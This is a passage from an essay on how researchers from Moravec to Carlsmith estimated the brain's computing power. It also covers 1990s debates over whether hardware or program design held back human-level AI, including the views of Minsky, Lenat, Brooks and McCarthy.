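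Yet by 1965 programs on these machines had proved theorems and solved calculus problems, which no fly can do. Moravec answered that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do both extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. When laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In 1991 he estimated that the average computer was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and common sense. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he accepted that, for reasoning, it could seem plausible that the hardware was sufficient and concepts were missing.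 He called the same diagnosis "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

His evidence from vision is that programs could do more as machines got faster. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Finding objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which implied that a robot would need about 10,000 MIPS to do it in a few seconds. Other fields also advanced once the freeze ended. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. At about 10 MIPS, programs became good at reading printed text using hand-built feature detectors. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples.

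Chess was the main exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects for publicity. Chess programs went from atrocious to world champion in forty years. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, some careful tuning and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. This is his best evidence, since chess had the computing power that the rest of AI lacked and progressed further.

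In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the pattern applied to AI as a whole. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they believed speed was the limit there, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Faster machines might do little for those problems. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake by addressing only the conscious surface of thought, when most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. So he accepted that knowledge is needed too. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help gather knowledge more quickly, Moravec said only that computing power was "the pacing factor" under current circumstances and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases.

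Hanson also argued that if progress depends on the speed of each researcher's machine, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a model in which computing costs halve every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials were necessary or what they cost. If hiring more people never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec plainly did not believe that. He thought progress needed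 both computing power and a great many attempts, and that computing power was the scarcer of the two in the 1990s.

Some AI laboratories owned parallel machines before the thaw, but Moravec had found them disappointing. During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot's mapping program onto a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. Communication delays between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk.

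### Robots and the animals they match

Moravec used animals both to describe what a given amount of computing power could do and to suggest how people would find the programs. In *The Universal Robot* he expected the best robots, then at the level of insects, to pass through four further stages:

- from 2000 to 2010, robots with a billion operations a second and roughly the brainpower of a reptile would follow fixed programs for tasks such as cleaning bathrooms;
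- from 2010 to 2020, robots would learn from signals of success and failure, as a small mammal does;
- from 2020 to 2030, robots as smart as monkeys would rehearse a task in a simulated world before acting;
- from 2030 to 2040, reasoning programs would work on the contents of that simulation and give robots most human abilities.

The stages differ, for example, in how a robot deals with hitting its elbow while chopping beef. The reptile-level robot keeps hitting it until somebody changes the program or moves the work elsewhere. A robot at the next level gradually learns to use its other hand. The monkey-level robot makes the mistake many times in simulation and then cooks without an accident.

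The sequence addresses the worry that nobody would know how to program a brain-sized computer. Evolution reached human intelligence through small steps that were each useful at the time, and Moravec thought engineers could follow a similar path, with customers paying for each step. He estimated that natural intelligence took at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. But a computer as powerful as a lizard's brain behaves like a lizard only if somebody finds the right program, and evolution had vastly more trials than any laboratory. The animal matched to each level of computing power also depended on how Moravec estimated the power of brains. He equated a billion operations a second with a reptile's brain in 1991, but with a guppy's by 2004, after he changed the basis of his estimate from neurons to volume.

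### Estimates from energy and from synapses

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle approached the problem through the brain's energy use. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from a total consumption of about 25 watts and allowed 10 watts for useful computing. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that acts as a capacitor, with a capacitance C of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage V of 0.11 volts. The energy this uses is

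½ × C × V² = about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules,

so 10 watts can pay for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To convert jumps into operations, Merkle estimated the distance between synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. This gives one synapse per millimetre, and therefore at most 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations a second. The spacing estimate is the weakest step, because it follows a signal along a single path, while a nerve fibre can branch and reach several synapses within a millimetre.

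Merkle compared the result with a direct count, in which about 10¹⁵ synapses working ten times a second give 10¹⁶ operations a second. He also repeated the retina calculation and got between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ for the brain, which he thought agreed well with Moravec. The agreement is partly luck, since he assumed that the retina works 100 times a second instead of ten and then multiplied by a brain-to-retina ratio of between 100 and 10,000. His overall range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

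The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reached a higher upper estimate. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the product to 10¹⁷. Before rounding, the product is 25 times Merkle's direct count, because Bostrom assumed half as many synapses but a firing rate ten times as high, and counted five bits where Merkle counted one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ and might be much lower.

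| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina program, scaled up 10,000 times | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina program, scaled up 100,000 times | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle, energy | Signals that 10 watts can power | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Merkle, direct count | Synapses × firing rate | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, upper bound | Synapses × firing rate × bits per signal | 10¹⁷ |

The rows count different things. Merkle and Bostrom counted events in the brain, many of which may be redundant, while Moravec counted the instructions a program needs to get a similar result. Their figures are therefore upper bounds, which are consistent with Moravec's estimate but don't confirm it. Bostrom also gave a lower bound of 10¹⁴, but he took it from Moravec.

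On Bostrom's assumptions, the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ in about 2015 or 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every twelve or eighteen months. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of their own. The thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power changed the date by only 11 to 16 years. Other critics thought each neuron did far more computation, which would push the date back further.

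### Whether the retina is typical

Moravec's estimate depends on the rest of the brain doing about as much computing for its size as the retina does. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in the same peer commentary as Hanson, explained why it might fail. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and has to be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might pack in significantly more computing power.

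Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. That ratio gives between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure, yet Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. His separate calculation, from the signals between groups of cells in the cortex, did give a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS.

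Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement computes more in the same space. He admitted that his figure could be wrong in either direction. It would be too high if evolution had packed more computing into the retina than into average tissue, which it may have done because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. It would be too low if the rest of the brain, which does not need to be transparent, had found better arrangements. Bostrom leaned towards the first possibility. He expected edge detection to be more thoroughly optimised than higher thought, and saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than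 the cortex.

These replies make the estimate a reasonable central guess, but they do not limit how wrong it could be. The retina also does much the same job throughout life, while other parts of the brain learn, and a program that only detects edges leaves out the computation needed for learning.

Moravec's method has an advantage over counting neurons or synapses because it compares results. The complexity inside a neuron does not matter, provided that the program does everything useful that the retina does. But the method works only where somebody has already written such a program, and in 1998 nobody could do this for most of the cortex. Bostrom recognized that without efficient substitutes for groups of a thousand neurons, researchers might have to simulate each neuron separately, at up to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If they could discover the substitutes only by first building a whole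 working brain, they would need the larger machine first, and Moravec's 10¹⁴ would describe the computing power needed for a human-level mind after somebody has found its design.

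## The case that the brain is far beyond any hardware in sight

In August 1992 Thinking Machines held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge reports that the participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biological tissue and that algorithms are central to them, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority believed that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people thought, in which case the computers of the day might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

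Vinge's few sentences appear to be the only published account of the workshop. His source was a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, and he doesn't say who attended or how many people held each view. The passage is good evidence that some people who expected thinking machines were also pessimistic about hardware, but it doesn't show how common that was.

The NEC SX-3's peak of 22 billion FLOP per second provides a rough baseline for converting these gaps into figures for the brain. Three orders of magnitude above it is about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to Moravec's figure in *Mind Children*. Ten orders above it is about 2 × 10²⁰, or 2 billion operations a second for each of 100 billion neurons. That is nearly as much per neuron as an eight-processor Cray Y-MP could do at its theoretical peak. Moravec's 1998 estimate was 1,000 instructions a second per neuron.

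Other people who studied the brain also thought engineers were far from matching it. *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993) imagines farm robots and says that nothing on the electronics market was remotely close to being as small and energy-efficient as they would need. The brains of insects and birds prove that such computers can exist, but the paper describes a "vast gap" between that proof and building one.

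### Enzymes as pattern recognisers

Vinge traced the pessimists' view to two works. The first was *Towards an Artificial Brain* (1989), by the computer scientist Michael Conrad and colleagues. Simple models treat a neuron as a switch that fires if the sum of its inputs is high enough, but Conrad thought much of the brain's computing happens among the molecules inside the cell.

His argument starts from enzymes, the proteins that control chemical reactions in cells. An enzyme can pick out one kind of molecule from a complicated mixture, and its response can depend on some features of its surroundings but not others. Conrad and Zauner (2000), in *Molecular Computing with Artificial Neurons*, called an enzyme "a powerful context sensitive pattern recognizer". In a neuron that uses enzymes this way, incoming signals change the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. The chemicals spread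 and react, and enzymes in different places respond to the resulting pattern and help determine whether the neuron fires. Such a neuron could respond to where and when its inputs arrive as well as to their total. Conrad and Zauner built a tabletop device that they loosely compared to such a neuron.

An enzyme recognises its target by fitting it, with many atoms pushing and pulling on one another at once. A digital computer simulating this would have to calculate the forces step by step, which would take a great deal of computation. In a later chapter, *Conformation-Based Computing*, Conrad and Zauner (2003) claimed that molecular computing opens up a realm of information processing "inaccessible to programmable machines". If "inaccessible" means requiring too much computation, this is a very large claim about computing power. If it means that no program could do the same job at any speed,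 better hardware would not help.

However, a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of estimates of the brain's computing power. Elaborate chemistry might produce a simple relation between inputs and outputs, which a short program could reproduce. Conrad's argument therefore shows that a neuron could be a powerful computer, but not that the brain uses it as one.

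### Counting the proteins in a neuron

The other work Vinge cited was *Computational Connectionism within Neurons* (1991), by the physicist Steen Rasmussen and colleagues. It placed the hidden computing in the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding that gives a cell its shape. The idea came largely from the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. In a note to the electronic edition of his book *Ultimate Computing* (1987), Hameroff dated his fascination with the subject to 1972. Hameroff (2014) recalled that he and a colleague first modelled parts of the cytoskeleton as switching circuits in 1982, and that he later worked with physicists on the version Rasmussen published.

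Their model concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide with walls made of a protein called tubulin. Each tubulin takes one of two shapes, which stand for 0 and 1, depending on the electrical influence of its six nearest neighbours. The whole lattice updates about once a nanosecond. In simulations, patterns of 0s and 1s move along the tube, meet and form new patterns. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks*, Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues joined several tubes with linking proteins, which also brought in signals from the cell's membrane, and treated the result as a network that could adapt. A companion paper by Hameroff, Karampurwala and Rasmussen, *Adaptive behavior in sub-neural microtubule automata*, suggested that these networks help regulate changes in the strength of synapses, which would connect them to learning.

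*Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001) shows how much this view raises the estimate for each neuron. The usual method counts synapses:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 10³ operations a second = 10¹⁸ operations a second.

The microtubule method counts tubulins:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁷ tubulins × 10⁹ operations a second = 10²⁷ operations a second.

The estimate for each neuron rises from ten million operations a second to ten million billion, an increase of nine orders of magnitude. Most of the increase comes from the switching speed, which is the least certain of the numbers. The movements measured in experiments listed in the same essay are much slower. In one experiment kinks travelled along microtubules at about 2,000 tubulins a second, and in another the tubes vibrated between 100 and 650 times a second. These are mechanical movements, so they do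 not rule out faster electrical switching. But if tubulins switched a thousand times a second instead of a billion, the total for the whole brain would be 10²¹ operations a second, fairly close to the workshop pessimists' figure.

Other estimates from the same school vary widely. Tuszynski (2006) assumed a gigabyte of processing capacity in each of ten billion neurons, with changes every nanosecond, and got 10²⁸. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that a speaker's microtubule model at that year's Singularity Summit gave 10²⁵. Carlsmith attributes only 10²¹ to Tuszynski in 2006. Measurements are plainly not constraining these estimates much, since they differ by a factor of ten million.

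Hameroff and his colleagues had a reasonable motive for looking inside the cell. A paramecium, a single cell with no synapses, can swim and avoid obstacles, so some information processing must go on inside it. But *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* notes that cells of all kinds typically contain about 10⁷ tubulins. If each switched a billion times a second, one paramecium would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 estimate for a human brain. By the same count, a liver cell would compute about as much as a neuron. Either nearly all of this switching contributes nothing to behaviour, or it doesn't occur at anything like that rate.

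Computer chips show how misleading such a count can be. A V100, a graphics chip used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Carlsmith points out that its actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might multiply transistors by ticks and get 2 × 10¹⁹, which is 200,000 times too high, because one useful piece of arithmetic takes many transistors switching together.

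Energy also limits how much the brain can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10²⁷ switches erased a bit, the brain would use about 3 million watts, but Merkle put its total consumption at about 25 watts. In 2016 Sandberg used the same principle to cap the brain at about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Reversible operations need not erase anything, so this does not strictly limit the total number of operations. The workshop pessimists' position is also well within the limit, because 2 × 10²⁰ erasures a second would take less than a watt.

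### Thirty-three doublings

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes about 33 doublings to close. If computing power doubles every 18 months from 1992, that takes 50 years, which puts hardware parity in 2042. At the same rate, a gap of three orders would have closed in 2007. With a doubling every 12 or 24 months, the larger gap takes 33 or 66 years. Closing it by 2030, the end of Vinge's window, would require a doubling about every 14 months, and would still leave no time for the software lag he expected.

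A ten-billionfold shortfall therefore delays the Singularity by a few decades if the doublings continue. But Vinge wrote that if the pessimists were right, "we might never see a Singularity". In that case he expected hardware to start to level off in the early 2000s, when design became too complex to automate.

The size of the gap determines how long the trend has to last. If progress had stopped in 2003, after about seven doublings, computers would have been about 160 times as fast as in 1992. That would have reduced a gap of three orders of magnitude to a factor of six, which a determined buyer could cover by paying for a bigger machine, but a gap of ten orders would still have been nearly eight orders, far beyond any budget.

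Vinge thought this future would probably look like a golden age, with very powerful hardware and astonishing signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up" and progress would end. He compared it to the future Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent had written that transhuman intelligence, if it were developed, would prove his projections wrong.

The levelling-off did not come when predicted. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer in use by 2020, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is 18 million times the speed of the SX-3, or 24 doublings in 28 years, about one every 14 months. Part of this gain came from larger budgets, since Fugaku cost about $1 billion and the traditional supercomputers of 1992 cost about $30 million. For the same money, speed rose about half a million times, or one doubling every 18 months.

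Some AI data centres built since 2024 contain more than 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Their combined speed of over 10²⁰ operations a second is close to what the pessimists thought one brain might do. Companies reached it nearly two decades before 2042 because they were willing to spend billions of dollars on a single installation. These operations are less precise than the ones supercomputer makers counted in 1992, but Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough to model signals at synapses.

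### Objections that faster computers cannot meet

Vinge mentioned two other reasons the Singularity might never happen, one from the physicist Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and one from the philosopher John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Neither reason is about the amount of computing power.

Penrose argued that for any sound, fixed set of mathematical rules, people can see the truth of some statement that the rules cannot prove. He concluded that conscious thought involves a non-computable process, one that no program can simulate. If he is right, no number of doublings of computing power will let an ordinary computer do everything a person can.

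Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers might be perfect, yet the person would understand none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, however well it performs. Vinge treated this as another reason a Singularity might not happen, but it threatens his forecast less than Penrose's argument does. A machine that designed better chips than any engineer would speed up progress whether or not it understood what it was doing. Searle's argument would rule out Vinge's "awake" computers, but most of the consequences Vinge predicted depend on what the machines can do.

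Penrose's objection later became linked to microtubules. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996), Hameroff and Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in these tubes. They suggested that a tubulin could be in both of its shapes at once, a superposition, until a process related to gravity settled it into one. For the proposal to work, these superpositions must last for tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that disturbances from the warm, wet surroundings would destroy them in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, more than a hundred billion times too soon. Supporters disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times.

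Tegmark's calculation is a serious objection to the quantum proposal, but it does not refute the model that the workshop pessimists cited. In Rasmussen's simulations each tubulin is always in one shape or the other, so there is no superposition to destroy. The case against the enormous tubulin counts rests instead on the arguments about the paramecium, transistors and energy use.

Quantum computing in the brain would not make it non-computable either. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* notes that quantum computers can solve only the problems ordinary computers can solve, though they solve some much faster. Penrose's conclusion therefore needs new physics as well as quantum effects in neurons.

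### What later work found in neurons

The best later support for the pessimists comes from the neuron's electrical activity, not from microtubules. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, and two signals that arrive close together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In simple models, dendrites only carry the signals inwards to be added up.

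David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the cortex, then trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. In the version they published in 2021, a network needed five to eight layers to predict the output well. The difficulty came mainly from one type of receptor, NMDA. When they removed it from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

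Carlsmith used the 2020 preprint to calculate that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate for each of its 10¹¹ neurons, the brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, ten times as much as the workshop pessimists suggested. This estimate assumes that NMDA receptors and dendrites affect how neurons fire, which neuroscientists generally accept, and it doesn't require a speculative theory about proteins.

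Still, the network's size is only an upper bound on what the imitation requires. Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller one would probably work, and in 2023 a group led by Aaron Spieler imitated the same simulated neuron with a model that had about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. Carlsmith also warned against confusing the computing needed to predict a system with the computing the system does. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they can't use the hurricane to run their programs. Beniaguev's group suggested a direct test, training a living neuron on a task that normally needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would make the case for the high figure much stronger.

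The branching structure of dendrites is also a reason to expect them to add less to the computation required. A simple model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then performs one more complicated operation on the sum might use 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs were divided among ten branches, each doing its own addition and complicated operation before passing on the result, the neuron could perform more complex computations, but the total would rise only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these extra operations cannot exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. The limit is weaker if a program must recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when no signal arrives.

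New work on the retina has also raised questions about Moravec's estimate. He counted edge and motion detection, but the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points. Networks that predict the retina's output from natural images imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure of a billion. Scaling this up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. However, a good image-recognition network needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to classify ten pictures a second with roughly human accuracy. Such a network presumably does part of the retina's job and much that the retina can't do, which suggests that the retina models are larger than necessary.

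Carlsmith put most weight on counting signals at synapses, as Merkle and Bostrom had. He used much lower firing rates than they did, because the brain could not afford the energy for theirs. By one estimate he cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes a second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal, the range is

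10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

He found that reasonable allowances for learning and for each neuron's decision to fire also fit within this range. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 per cent.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude above the NEC SX-3 | Parity at one doubling every 18 months |
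|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop optimists | Up to 2 × 10¹³ | 3 | 2007 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 4.7 | 2015 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 6.7 | 2025 |
| Workshop pessimists | 2 × 10²⁰ | 10 | 2042 |
| Seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 11 | 2047 |
| Tubulin count | 10²⁷ | 16.7 | 2075 |

*Dates count from 1992 and apply to the largest computers.*

Carlsmith stressed that his probabilities are judgments. He is not a neuroscientist, and he suspected that the more than 30 experts he consulted leaned towards low estimates. Some researchers still think that standard models leave out too much. In *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), the biologist Tecumseh Fitch argued that a neuron stores information in the structure of its dendrites and in chemical marks on its genes as well as in its synapses, and that it far exceeds the simple adding unit of an artificial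 network. He may well be right about neurons, but to reach the pessimists' figure, the low end of Carlsmith's range would have to be too small by seven orders of magnitude and the high end by more than three.

The pessimists' figure is therefore unlikely but not impossible. Much larger estimates are usually for simulating the brain in physical detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, for example, estimated that simulating every molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second. A machine that only had to do what the brain does could leave out most of that detail, if its builders knew which details mattered.

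The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If each neuron needed the full seven-layer network, simulating the whole worm would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than a tenth of what one V100 can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote his survey, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and he did not think a shortage of computing power was the main reason.

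## The case that the right design is the bottleneck

Several of the best-known AI researchers of the 1990s thought that faster computers would be welcome but would not amount to a mind until somebody worked out how to organise one. In their view, human-level machines, like the simulated roundworm, were held up mainly by something other than a lack of computing power. They disagreed about what was missing, and some thought that others were working on the wrong thing entirely.

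### Many ways to represent the same thing

Marvin Minsky (1996) wrote in *Smart Machines* that computers were already "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", meaning complicated minds like those Freud and Piaget had theorised about. But someone first had to describe those minds clearly enough for programmers to program them. Minsky was not hostile to fast hardware, having helped found both MIT's AI laboratory and Thinking Machines.

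Minsky had reached this view through a failure in the 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert started a project to build robots with eyes and hands. One method looked for the edges of an object, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to a decoration on its surface. Another looked for surfaces by their texture and shading, and it also worked only some of the time. Minsky concluded that no single method would ever be reliable and that the robot needed several, whereas programmers had learned to pick one good method and remove its bugs. He noticed that almost any error stops an ordinary program, while a person who fails one way tries another, for example by recognising a friend's voice or walk when they can't see the face.

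In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) applied the same reasoning to knowledge. AI researchers had invented about a dozen ways to represent what a program knows, including if-then rules, logical formulas and neural networks, and argued over which was best. Minsky thought hard problems required several at once. A person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" pictures the scene, has some sense of what handing over a book feels like, knows the usual sequence of events in giving, and makes assumptions about Mary's motives. The usual sequence is enough to work out who has the book now, but it doesn't help much in guessing whether Jack is pleased.

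Minsky thought AI mainly lacked management, meaning machinery that coordinates different representations and switches to another when one gets stuck. He had proposed some parts for it in *The Society of Mind* (1986). A "polyneme" would activate matching entries in several representations at once, and a "microneme" would bias all of them towards the current situation. These mechanisms were hypothetical, and they read more like descriptions of tasks than designs an engineer could build.

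Minsky did grant that hardware had held back one approach, neural networks, which had needed more computing and memory than 1960s machines could supply. Faster computers had since made them promising at recognising patterns, but he did not expect speed alone to take them much further. The networks of 1990 had a nearly uniform structure, with everything connected to everything else, so he thought they could do only one thing at a time and lacked adequate short-term memory. That made them unable to parse sentences or search a tree of possibilities. Much larger networks now parse sentences very well, although their structure also differs from the kind he criticised.

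### Common sense as a stock of facts

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought the missing ingredient was knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), they argued that a program performs well mainly because it knows a lot about its task, and only secondarily because it reasons cleverly. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, and their success in narrow fields was good evidence for this. The systems' failures suggested a second claim, that a program also needs to know a little about nearly everything, because when it meets something unexpected it has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject.

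MYCIN, an expert system from 1974, illustrates what such programs lacked. McCarthy (2007) explained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that it diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, hospitals or death. The doctors whose expertise went into it knew about all of these, but the program could not represent that knowledge, so it was useful only because its users had common sense.

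Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff wrote down, in a formal language, things that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as the fact that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. People would enter facts by hand until the program had enough of them to understand ordinary text, which Lenat and Feigenbaum hoped would happen around the mid-1990s. It would then learn mostly by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

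This is also a theory of accelerating progress, because the more knowledge the program has, the faster it can learn. The speed of the computer hardly matters in the early stages, when the program has to wait for people to type.

The plan's weakness is that nobody could say in advance how much knowledge would be enough. If a program with a million facts still can't read a newspaper, its builders can always reply that it needs ten million. More than twenty years after the Cyc project began, McCarthy described its collection as "large but spotty". He thought only a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts, but most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas.

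### Robots without a central model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* as Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He had argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that researchers should first build simple but complete creatures that can cope with the real world. Like Moravec, he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and see well than to get from there to human reasoning.

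Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected the sensors to the motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places it could see. Each layer worked without the ones above it, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot had no central map or list of facts about the room, so it used its sensors whenever it had to locate a wall.

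Such robots need very little computing power. The single-chip microcomputer let small groups, mostly of graduate students, build robots that worked in ordinary surroundings, where similar projects in the late 1960s had needed a "legion of engineers". The robots were good evidence that the right organisation can save a great deal of computation, at least at the level of insects, but much weaker evidence about people, who also plan for next year and talk about things they cannot see.

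Brooks wanted to find out how far the approach would go. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a five-year project to build a humanoid robot with moving eyes, hearing, speech and a dextrous arm. It would learn partly from people, who could guide its hand or tell it when it had done well. They argued that human thought grows out of having a body, so a program without one would lack the basis for much of what people know.

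Brooks and Stein's evidence included the case of a patient with brain damage. When he saw a picture of a dolphin, he could name it, say where dolphins live, and say that they can be trained and that the US military uses them. When asked what a dolphin was without the picture, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. Brooks and Stein inferred that the brain stores knowledge partly according to the sense through which a person learned it, so there may be no single entry for "dolphin". That counts against the idea that people store knowledge as Cyc does, but a machine could still work with its knowledge organised differently from the brain's.

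Brooks and Stein's argument about symbols applies more directly to machines. Engineers design digital circuits as if they contained only ones and zeros, but a mechanical switch bounces when it closes, and correcting for this requires thinking about the underlying voltages. Similarly, a program that reasons with the symbol "dolphin" still needs a way to get from the light reaching a camera to that symbol, which reasoning with symbols can't supply. Brooks and Stein still expected symbols to be invaluable to the people designing the robot, but they did not necessarily expect the robot itself to contain any.

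Brooks only partly fits this camp because he and Stein also thought that hardware had been a bottleneck. They attempted a humanoid in 1993 because "for the first time there is plausibly enough computation available". They planned to run the robot on a parallel computer, with many processors devoted to particular functions. Brooks had also argued that the computers available to earlier AI researchers had shaped their theories of intelligence. If he was right, hardware and design are hard to separate as bottlenecks, since people with slow computers may never think of the designs that need fast ones.

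### Fast enough since the 1970s

McCarthy took the strongest position on hardware. In a text he revised in November 2007, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Counting from the revision, he meant the computers of 1977, soon after Moravec had argued that AI needed the power of a million PDP-10s. If the sentence is older than the revision, he would have meant even slower machines. But McCarthy (1989) wrote that computers were not yet good enough for much AI work when Alan Turing died in 1954. On his view, computers became fast enough at some point between the mid-1950s and the 1970s.

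McCarthy supported this with the general rule that if people do a task better than computers, or if computers need a lot of computation to do it as well, then programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. The intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal people share the same mental mechanisms, and McCarthy took the differences in their intelligence to be matters of speed and memory. Whether or not Jensen was right about people, McCarthy thought computer programs had the reverse problem. They had plenty of speed and memory, but only the mechanisms that somebody understood well enough to program.

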